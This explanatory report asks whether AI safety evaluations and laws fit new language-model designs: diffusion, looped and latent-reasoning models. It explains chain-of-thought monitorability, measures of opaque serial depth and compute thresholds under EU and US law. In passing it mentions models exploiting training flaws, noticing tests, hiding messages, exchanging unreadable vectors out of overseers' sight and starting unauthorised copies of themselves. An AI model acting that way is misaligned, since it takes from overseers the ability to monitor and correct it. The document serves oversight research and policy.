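# Whether AI safety evaluations keep up with new model architectures

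## How language models generate text and how their safety is evaluated

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text and then tune it to follow instructions. Before they release a powerful model, they usually run safety evaluations, which test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users.

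Most of the tests, and most of the company policies and laws that call for them, date from a time when nearly all leading models worked alike. These models were transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. They wrote their answers one small piece at a time, from left to right, and did their longer reasoning in ordinary text. Developers have since built models that differ in one or more of these ways. How informative the old tests are for the new models depends on the details of how those models work.

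### Tokens, layers and forward passes

Software first cuts a model's input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A layer is a block of computation that revises these lists. In a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a second part that works on each position separately. A forward pass is one run through all the layers in order. A position's hidden state is its list of numbers at a given point in that pass.

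*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, describes how the last step of generation turns numbers back into text. The model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then outputs one token. If the hidden state also represented a near-tie between two continuations, the chosen token contains no information about the runner-up. Not all of this information is lost, because attention gives later positions access to the intermediate states of earlier ones. But in an ordinary transformer, the final result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token.

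That is why reasoning models produce text before the answer, called a chain of thought, which works as scratch paper. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the small example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The same prompt can be given to four kinds of model.

### One prompt, four ways of answering

**Autoregressive generation.** The model runs a forward pass over the prompt, picks one token, appends it, and runs another pass over the longer text. The probability of a whole text x of L tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

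p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

In Raschka's example, the model first tries 5 and 5. The sum is right but the product is 25, so it tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions again. The model cannot erase its first attempt and can only add text after it, which helps an observer see the false start and what followed in order.

The reasoning of older models was only ever partly readable, because their text doesn't show what happens inside each forward pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the text is still valuable evidence, because in a transformer any sufficiently long chain of sequential reasoning has to pass through it. They caution that the tokens aren't guaranteed to keep their ordinary meanings, though training on human writing makes that likely, and that some relevant reasoning may never be written down. Our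 arithmetic problem is also easy enough that a strong model might solve it in a single pass and write out the working anyway. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the visible text shows it.

**Masked diffusion.** A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made up entirely of blank positions. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. Whoever runs the model chooses the length of the answer and the number of steps. With twelve positions and four steps, for example, the model predicts all twelve tokens at once, keeps the three or so it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and predicts again with the kept tokens in view. After four rounds, all twelve positions are filled.

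Parallel prediction causes its own kind of mistake because, as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out, the model fills each position independently within a step. Suppose both number slots in our answer are split evenly between 3 and 7. Filling them in the same step gives "3 and 3" or "7 and 7" half the time, and in masked diffusion a token that has replaced a blank is not changed later. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, instead starts from 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and can overwrite any of them until the canvas is finished, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*.

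An observer can read a diffusion model's unfinished text after every step, but a draft that contains an answer does not explain how the model reached it. The model can also write out its working, but later tokens can influence earlier ones, so the working that appears above an answer may not have been written first. DiffusionGemma also passes a vector for each position from one step to the next, which blends the tokens under consideration according to their probabilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that people cannot read these vectors by default. The model usually takes 12 to 16 steps per canvas, and 48 at most.

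**A looped transformer** looks like the first case from the outside. It generates one token at a time, left to right, and writes out a chain of thought if the developer trained it to. It differs in the computation between tokens. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Raschka describes, sends its hidden states through the same 22 blocks twice before choosing each token, so it applies 44 blocks but stores weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for only 22. Press reports attribute some form of looping to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well.

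Looped models can make many more than two passes. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two entry layers, four looped layers and two exit layers. At 32 loops, it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation per token. In principle, such a model could try 5 and 5, reject it and settle on 3 and 7 before writing anything, and an observer would see only the result. Geiping and colleagues present looping as an alternative to putting intermediate steps into words. Raschka doubts that looping does much to hide a model's reasoning, because the model still produces text and a bigger conventional model also writes less when it makes fewer mistakes. The two views may differ less than they seem to, since two loops are very different from 32.

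**Latent reasoning.** The fourth kind of model is designed to reason without writing words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Coconut, which inserts a marker after the question to switch the model into a latent mode. In this mode, the model feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input, without choosing a token. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", a second marker switches it back to language. For our prompt, the record would consist of the question, a few vectors and "3 and 7".

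The researchers trained the model on examples with written reasoning, replacing the written steps with vectors in stages. They found that one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model rules out bad options gradually instead of committing to one early. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the gains over written reasoning came on logic puzzles that need a lot of search. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of a written token at about 15 bits and that of a typical hidden state at about 40,960 bits, though a model may use far less of the hidden state's capacity.

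An observer can read the question and the answer, but the vectors in between have no inherent meaning as text, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) observes. A researcher can still pass a vector through the model's output step to see which tokens it most resembles. This is useful, but the result is an interpretation and could be a poor one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) leaves open whether these vectors should count as readable states. The choice greatly affects its measure, opaque serial depth, which is the longest run of sequential computation between two states that people can interpret.

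### Architecture and generation scheme are separate questions

Many recent models also differ from the classic transformer in how they store their context. Standard attention keeps a separate entry for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear-attention and state-space layers compress all the earlier text into a state of fixed size, so the model can't look up individual past tokens there. Most developers who use such layers mix them with standard ones. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, report that Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, two large open models, have three linear layers for every layer of full attention. Of the 27 releases from 2026 that they could classify, 17 were hybrids, although that count includes mixtures of different kinds of attention and the sample is curated. The form of the output usually stays the same.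 For example, *StateX* (2025) describes two designs of this type, Mamba2 and gated linear attention, which are both trained to predict the next token. Evaluators therefore don't need new methods to read the output, but they might well want to recheck how such a model handles an instruction that appears early in a long document.

Diffusion can change the output procedure while keeping the network. LLaDA is an ordinary transformer without the causal mask, the rule that stops each position from using information from later ones. Google made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive transformer, and Coconut began as plain GPT-2. So whether a model is a transformer does not determine whether it writes left to right, or vice versa.

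A model's architecture is the fixed design of its layers, how they connect and what passes between them. Its generation scheme is the procedure that turns computation into output. A looped transformer has an altered architecture but still uses an autoregressive scheme. Some models mix schemes. DiffusionGemma refines 256 tokens in parallel and then moves on to the next 256, so it works from left to right between paragraph-sized blocks. Documents use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Engels and colleagues, for instance, count the repeated refinement steps as part of the "architecture". By that definition, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 have different architectures even though their underlying transformer is the same.

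### Who evaluates a model, and under what rules

An evaluation needs a set of tasks, a model in a particular configuration and a way of scoring the results. Someone also has to decide whether to run it, how to run it properly and what happens if the model scores badly. Four kinds of institution share that work.

Developers are the first to evaluate a model because they have it before anyone else does. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for, when they test, and what they will do about the results. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. When a model comes out, the developer usually reports its tests and safeguards in a system card. Frameworks provide detail and early warning, but their weakness is that the company writes the rules, runs the tests and can revise both.

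Law can make some of this compulsory. It determines which developers and models are covered, what developers must disclose and what happens if they don't. Several laws decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is appealing mainly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

Legal texts tend to describe test methods in general terms, and technical standards supply the details. A standard from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization can specify how to choose test tasks, which settings to record and how to report uncertainty. Without agreement on these points, two laboratories can both test the same model correctly and get different results.

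The developer's account is checked by outside evaluators, including government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. What they can find depends heavily on their access. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product sees the output. An embedded evaluator, whose access is close to an employee's, may also see the chain of thought, the training history and the company's unpublished results.

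These parts are meant to overlap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, it recommends layering several methods, including capability evaluations, threat modelling and incident reports. Layers help when they fail for different reasons. If a law, a framework and an outside evaluator all rely on the same assumption about how models work, all three can fail on a new design that doesn't fit it.

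### Four assumptions under strain

Some safety methods assume that a model writes from left to right. A filter that reads an answer as it appears can cut it off at the first dangerous line, but a diffusion model refines the whole passage together, so no line comes first. Some tests also compare the probabilities a model assigns to different answers. An autoregressive model gives these exactly, as the product above. LLaDA gives only a bound on each probability, and Nie and colleagues estimate that bound by repeatedly masking random parts of the text. ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* treats left-to-right order as a bias built into one family of models, and a test can easily have the same bias.

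**Reasoning is readable.** Korbak and colleagues report that evaluators reading chains of thought have caught models exploiting flaws in their training tasks, models noticing that they were being tested, and broken tests. Latent reasoning, which isn't written out as text, could take that evidence away. They suggest that developers who adopt such an architecture should document the decision in the system card. They also warn that chains of thought may become less informative even in ordinary transformers, for example if developers scale up reinforcement learning (training by reward) or train the chain of thought to look good.

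**Training compute tracks capability**, but less closely in looped models, because some of their capability comes from computation at the time of use. Geiping and colleagues' model has 3.5 billion parameters. Without further training, its scores on reasoning tests kept improving, sometimes dramatically, as it used more computation, up to a load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. The savings in training itself seem smaller, as Raschka cites a September 2026 estimate that looped models reach the same prediction error with about 7 to 18 percent less training compute. That reduction would matter only for a model already close to a legal threshold. The link is also weakening more generally, for reasons largely unrelated to architecture. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from refinement after the main training run.

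With many of the new designs, what a model can do depends on the settings it is run with as well as on its weights. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of steps in LLaDA, or the number of loops in Geiping and colleagues' model. Hao and colleagues took a single set of Coconut weights and varied only the number of continuous thoughts, and accuracy on their logic puzzles rose with that number. Test results at one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another. Memory could also make a model's behavior change over time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that stores internal vectors from one query to the next, reads them back and processes them further. Such a model could behave differently after a month of use than it did when evaluated, even with the same weights, and the stored vectors might not help explain why.

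## Describing how far a new design departs from earlier models

Judging whether old test results still apply to a new model requires knowing how much the design has changed, and public descriptions are often too vague for this. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, wrote about GPT-6 Astra after a press report that OpenAI had given it "a new architecture". That phrase could mean running two dozen layers twice or replacing written reasoning with vectors, and these changes differ enormously in how much reasoning they let a model do without writing anything down.

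A layer count gives a number for comparing designs, but it can miss large changes, because some designs get much longer computations out of the same number of layers. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) puts today's leading models at around 100 layers, the same as GPT-3 six years ago. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design in which one part of the network passes its final state for each token into its computation for the next. If that part had 12 layers, each token would still go through 12, but after 1,000 tokens the longest path would run through 12,000. Zhang has not yet shown that this improves reasoning. *Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds internal states to each layer that persist from token to token. Its models have 22 layers and one of its comparison transformers has 40, so the new design would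 look simpler if judged by layer count alone.

It isn't clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales a list of numbers, is a separate layer, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain layer. They avoid the problem by counting elementary operations instead of layers.

### Opaque serial depth

The method treats a model's computation as a circuit. Each gate in the circuit does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and wires carry the result to later gates. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so running operations in parallel adds no extra depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first round can add four pairs at once. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, which is why all the formulas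 below contain logarithms.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function (a simple nonlinear function), so its depth is 2. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function, so its depth is 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, so its depth is 3. The network's total depth is 9.

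Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The number of gates must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a huge lookup table would make every model look shallow. Nobody can search through all possible circuits, so researchers construct one that works and report its depth as an upper bound.

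The last step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through a marked point. For an ordinary transformer, the marked points are the tokens.

This makes the case for written reasoning more precise. Results from the top of a transformer return to the bottom layer only as tokens, so a path that avoids tokens can pass through each layer only once, however long the text is. For L layers, hidden states of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to split the chain and carry intermediate results forward in the text.

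The argument is good, but it assumes that some tasks need long chains of dependent steps and that no clever circuit can do them in a few. Complexity theorists widely believe this, and under their conjectures one such task is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions step by step under uncertainty. But they have not proved the assumption, and confident beliefs in this field are sometimes wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident about how fast computers could in principle multiply large matrices, until OpenAI proved a different answer. The theory also describes only how depth grows, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how many steps a particular model can manage before it has to write something.

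Not every harmful act requires long reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, hope that many of the worst ones do. Their examples include a model starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, which would probably require it to make and revise a plan. Elaborate schemes plausibly need long reasoning, but it is less plausible that slipping one bad line into a program does.

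Other designs weaken the argument to different degrees. With general recurrent layers, which pass a state from each token to the next, the bound becomes (L + T) log D, so longer text adds depth. Coconut-style latent reasoning multiplies the depth of a full pass by the number of latent steps, if the vectors count as unreadable. With a memory of vectors that persists between queries, the model's layers, width and text length do not limit the depth.

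### Which steps count as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which points to mark: test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state at that point, or look at what training optimised that state to do. Sheffield and colleagues turn the training-based approach into a fixed rule, and call the resulting measure NLS depth. A point in the circuit counts as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires all of the following:

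- Pretraining (the initial training on human-made material) taught the model to produce such material at that point. Code, data files, images and audio qualify as well as prose. So does text from another model's natural-language-rooted points, which lets developers train one model on another's output.
- Nobody has expanded the set of possible outputs. Virtually every token must have got its meaning from pretraining or have a plain assigned one, such as a marker for the end of a text. Coconut's vectors fail here. So does "abstract chain of thought", where a model reasons in newly added tokens that correspond to no words.
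- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data. This closes a loophole. A developer could train a translator to turn hidden states into paragraphs and back again, then put it between reasoning steps. The record would look like English, but the paragraphs would only be packaging for vectors.
- Training has not sent corrections backwards through the token as if it were a continuous quantity. Backpropagation, the usual way of adjusting a model's weights, works back from an error through the computation that caused it. If it passed through the token in this way, it could reshape the token into whatever suited the next layer, regardless of its meaning in language.

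The group thinks the last condition probably follows from the others, but states it separately because violating it seems an especially likely way for reasoning to become unreadable. The condition allows ordinary reinforcement learning, since its corrections start at the chosen token and don't pass back through it from later computation.

The two papers disagree about at least one technique already in use. Some models feed back a blend of several candidate tokens, weighted by probability, instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, since it consists of tokens and the training hasn't changed. They also cite experiments in which only a few of the blended reasoning paths mattered. Sheffield and colleagues would not call it readable, because such blends did not appear in pretraining. Under their view, the depth of a model that reasons through 100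 blended steps is 100 times as large. They also class DiffusionGemma, which carries vectors from step to step, as a high-depth model. The stricter view seems the safer default for deciding whether to test a model again, because a mistake would lead to some unnecessary testing rather than leave real changes unexamined.

### Calculating NLS depth

Formally, a computation has NLS depth at most D if an admissible circuit can represent it with no opaque path longer than D. An admissible circuit has at most 10²⁶ gates, each of which takes two 32-bit values and returns one, using any function. The model's weights are constants built into the gates. The circuit may differ from the model in details such as rounding, but it has to behave the same way, so a shallower model that only matches the original's test scores doesn't count.

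For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers the model keeps for each position) and S is the context length in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up.

The terms come from the long sums in each layer. Three of them run over about d numbers. A fourth runs over the layer's wider inner part, typically 4d numbers, and contributes ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2. Attention adds a sum over the S positions in the context and another over roughly 128 numbers, and the second of these contributes 7. Everything else takes about eight more gates, so the 17 is the sum of 2, 7 and 8.

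Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. These sizes are 2¹³ and 2¹⁷, so each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. The whole model comes to 60 × 86 = 5,160. The same model could be changed in several ways:

| Version of the model | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Eight times the context length | 60 × 89 | 5,340 |
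| Twice the hidden size | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
| Every layer run twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Every layer run 32 times | 32 × 5,160 | 165,120 |
| 100 latent reasoning steps | 100 × 5,160 | 516,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source chain-of-thought model has an NLS depth above 17,000. They don't know the figures for closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth. Running every layer twice therefore keeps our model well within the range of existing models, and gives it the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model of the same width. Four passes would give it a depth of 20,640, more than any of the open models. With 100 latent steps, it would be about 30 times as deep as the deepest open model.

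Evaluators should compare a new model's depth with the previous model's, as well as with the ceiling of 17,000, because depth normally rises slowly. In open models it has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this trend with standard scaling laws and a fivefold yearly growth in training compute, and estimate that depth would rise by about 22 percent a year, doubling every three to four years. The estimate is rough because it combines one trend with another. Still, a developer that loops a whole model twice gets several years' worth of ordinary growth in a single release.

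Multiplying by the number of loops doesn't always give the right depth, because depth also depends on how the model uses its cache, the store of attention entries for earlier tokens. In a simple looped model, the first pass over a new token reads what the first pass stored for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues also propose a version in which different passes share cache entries. The first pass over a new token can then read what a late pass stored for an earlier one, so the late result returns to the start of the loop without becoming text. Sheffield and colleagues say that depth in this version grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A reader could then infer little about the depth of a long answer from a promise of "only two loops". The first version of Sheffield and colleagues' document, which Redwood Research published in September 2026, didn't mention this case, but the November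 version does.

Recurrence can also add less depth than it appears to. Mamba passes a hidden state from each token to the next, but its update is simple enough that a parallel computation gives the same result with extra depth that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. The definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when a developer runs it one token at a time.

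Depth figures can be compared only if they come from the same counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand, while their automatic calculator gave 5,728. Sheffield and colleagues calculated 1,954 for the same model, and their rough formula gives 1,976. Their counts are lower because their gates can do more at once, such as handling several 16-bit numbers in one step. Two developers could therefore report depths of 2,000 and 5,000 for models with the same design.

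### Where the number misleads

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, has a very high NLS depth for its number of layers. Each of its 61 layers runs a normalisation procedure called Sinkhorn-Knopp twice, and each run adds about 100 gates, so the procedure adds about 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 to the depth. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it couldn't hide any worrying reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider counting these steps a flaw in their definition. Without them, the deepest remaining path is 25 percent shorter. They suggest that a developer in this position could explain the exception by disclosing how much computation the procedure does and how many learned weights it uses.

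Kimi K3's linear-attention layers also give it more depth per layer than a standard transformer, but this depth is harder to dismiss because the layers have learned weights and process the model's main stream of information. The group finds the extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. No simple correction works for both models. The group suggests that a future version could weight each path by how much computation happens along it.

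These errors are small compared with a hundredfold increase from latent reasoning, but they could change the conclusion when the difference is only twofold. If a figure doubles, an evaluator should check which operations lie on the longest path before drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning.

The measure also leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. NLS depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, or if a developer trains a model to compress several written steps into one forward pass. A model trained on the outputs of a much deeper one also keeps its own low NLS depth, though Sheffield and colleagues warn that it might learn skills it couldn't have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its text. They accept these gaps because they want a number that developers can determine before training starts.

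Text diffusion models can have low depth even when their reasoning is hard to read. LLaDA passes only tokens and blanks between its steps, so each step counts as readable and more steps add no depth. But Sheffield and colleagues suspect that such models reason much less legibly than models that write text in order.

NLS depth can also miss changes in how models communicate. If agents already reason in long chains of vectors and their developer lets them exchange vectors instead of English messages, NLS depth might barely change, but overseers would lose the messages. Agents can also share parts of their caches, which Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) identifies as a way to get worrying hidden communication with only a small increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues propose a companion measure, the largest amount of computation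 that any group of models does together without readable text between them. Unlike depth, this measure would rise sharply when a developer connected many agents in this way.

A design sets the maximum depth, but a trained model may use much less of it. Vegesna and Dahal point out that many layers in a transformer contribute very little. They estimate the depth a model really uses by decoding its prediction after every layer and finding the layer from which it stays close to the final prediction. This estimate might be a better guide to how the model works, but it requires a trained model. Tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning also require one, and their results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's best performance.

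### What a developer would have to disclose

Before training a model, a developer can calculate its NLS depth from the architecture, the training plan and how it plans to run the model. For a standard transformer, the formula requires only the number of layers, the hidden size and the context length. Including the number of attention heads, the inner width of the layers and the type of attention allows a closer estimate.

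For newer designs, what passes between steps matters more. An evaluator needs to know the maximum number of loops or latent steps the model will use, whether passes share cache entries, and whether anything besides ordinary tokens goes from one step to the next. The training plan shows whether the developer added new tokens or sent corrections back through existing ones. Vectors stored in memory also matter because they can extend a chain of reasoning from one session into the next, as do weight updates made while the model is answering. Sheffield and colleagues count these updates towards depth, but not ordinary training between sessions.

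The calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released calculates a model's depth directly from its code, if the code is written in JAX, a Google programming library. It takes a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand takes several hours, and it overestimates the hand-calculated depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28 percent. People still have to extend it to operations it doesn't yet support and decide which points count as readable.

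Developers will often want to keep the design secret. Redwood Research suggests that they publish their counting method and report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, calculated in the same way. A developer would then have to apply any trick that lowers its own figure to the open model too. Outside evaluators could check the claim without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report problems to them. That is weaker than checking the code, but much better than an unexplained number. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's has roughly this form, except that GPT-4 is closed too, so outsiders can't calculate the baseline.

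The proposal calls for reporting both the largest depth among models in significant use and a typical depth, and it also covers internal prototypes near the frontier. The largest depth matters because a developer may let a model run two loops on easy questions and 32 on hard ones, and an average could hide the setting that needs testing.

A useful description of the looped model in the example would list 60 layers, each run twice, with separate cache entries for each pass and only ordinary tokens carried forward. It would also give the NLS depth, 10,320, and the previous model's depth calculated by the same method. If the developer left out the cache detail, the true depth could be many times higher.

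## Deciding whether the law covers the model

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States are not limited to transformers or to models that write one token at a time, so any of them can cover a looped or diffusion model. The EU, California and New York mostly determine coverage by training compute, while the US federal government uses a classified test of hacking ability. A model's design still affects whether it is covered, because it changes how much compute training takes and how capable the model is.

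### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market. Article 3(63) defines this as a model that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, but only as an example of a training method. Masked diffusion would fit the example anyway, since the model learns to fill in blanks. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, records that the legislators wanted a definition based on "key functional characteristics", meaning what a model can do.

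The definition of a general-purpose model is flexible but hard to apply, since a company can't easily tell how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule depends on the type of output, not how the model produces it, so text from a diffusion model counts like any other text.

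The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, the Commission says a model trained with 10²⁴ operations isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below 10²³ can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

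Keeping a model in-house may not take it out of scope. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. A company might use a model with an experimental architecture extensively in-house before any customer sees it.

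### Estimating training compute

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission applies it to an image diffusion model that took 200,000 chip-hours, assuming a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, and gets about 10²³ operations. This method works for any architecture, but it requires records that usually only the developer has.

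Outsiders more often use the second method, a formula based on the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition. Backpropagation takes about four more.

The model's design matters here because the Commission recommends the formula only for "some dense" transformer language models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The general method for neural networks multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass.

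iLLaDA, which Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced as a successor to LLaDA, is a diffusion model with about 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. Its network is a dense transformer, so the short formula works:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³

Diffusion doesn't change this count. Training blanks out half the tokens on average, and the model learns only from predicting those, but the network still processes every position. The repeated refinement steps happen when someone uses the model, so they don't count as training. Fine-tuning does count, and it adds 300 billion tokens, or 2.5 percent, because Nie and colleagues used a 25-billion-token set 12 times and the Commission's worked examples count repeated data each time.

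The looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B needs more care. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives 3 billion parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors) and 28 trillion pretraining tokens. The short formula gives:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³

This estimate is about half the true figure because it leaves out the second pass through the layers. Training took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, or at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ counting the billion or so embedding parameters, which are outside the loop. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), a study of looped models with up to a billion parameters, also counts reused parameters once, so it reports training operations separately from tokens.

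The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that used the short formula for Nanbeige would be off by about 100 percent. The error wouldn't change how Nanbeige is classified, because both results fall between the same two thresholds. But a larger looped model could come out at 6 × 10²⁴ by the short formula, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and at 1.2 × 10²⁵ by a proper count, above it. Anyone assessing a looped model needs to know whether the published figure includes every pass.

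The original LLaDA falls just above or just below the Commission's rule of thumb of 10²³ floating-point operations, depending on whether its embeddings are counted. Nie and colleagues list 8.02 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Leaving out the embeddings reduces the parameter count to 6.98 billion and the result to 9.6 × 10²². The Commission's formula uses total parameters, so the first result is the right one, but the permitted error is larger than the difference between the two.

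### When the EU presumes systemic risk

iLLaDA and Nanbeige are both well past 10²³, and both answer questions across mathematics, code and general knowledge, so both are very likely general-purpose models. That brings duties such as technical documentation, which has to describe the architecture, although open-source models can be exempt from some of them. The duty to evaluate a model for serious risks applies only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 2026, presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. iLLaDA would have needed about 17 times as much training compute to reach that line, and Nanbeige about 10 times.

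The presumption is a proxy for the actual test, which is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks these capabilities. The Commission strongly advises developers who argue this to describe anything that bears on the model's capabilities, and it lists architecture as the first example. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to exclude.

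The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the types of input and output. None of these requires a particular architecture, but the number of parameters understates how capable looped models are. According to its developer, Nanbeige outperforms Gemma4-12B, which has roughly three times as many parameters, on a range of tasks that require acting over many steps.

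So the law lets the EU deal with a very capable model that took little compute to train, but the developer's duty to notify the Commission depends on compute, because the Commission had not adopted any other trigger when it wrote the guidelines. A developer has to give notice within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. If the model never crosses the threshold, the Commission has to find out about its capabilities some other way and then act.

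Compute is an even weaker guide when one company converts another's model to a new generation scheme. According to the *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Dream 7B is a diffusion model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model. Nie and colleagues put the conversion at 0.6 trillion tokens, on top of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion. That is about 3 percent, so a company making such a change today would stay far below the limit, even though the new model generates text by a different method.

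The outcome differs if the original developer does the conversion. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and counts the compute toward the model's total. This rule would presumably cover Google's conversion of Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a threshold ten times higher. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives it as 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. The law mainly targets large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

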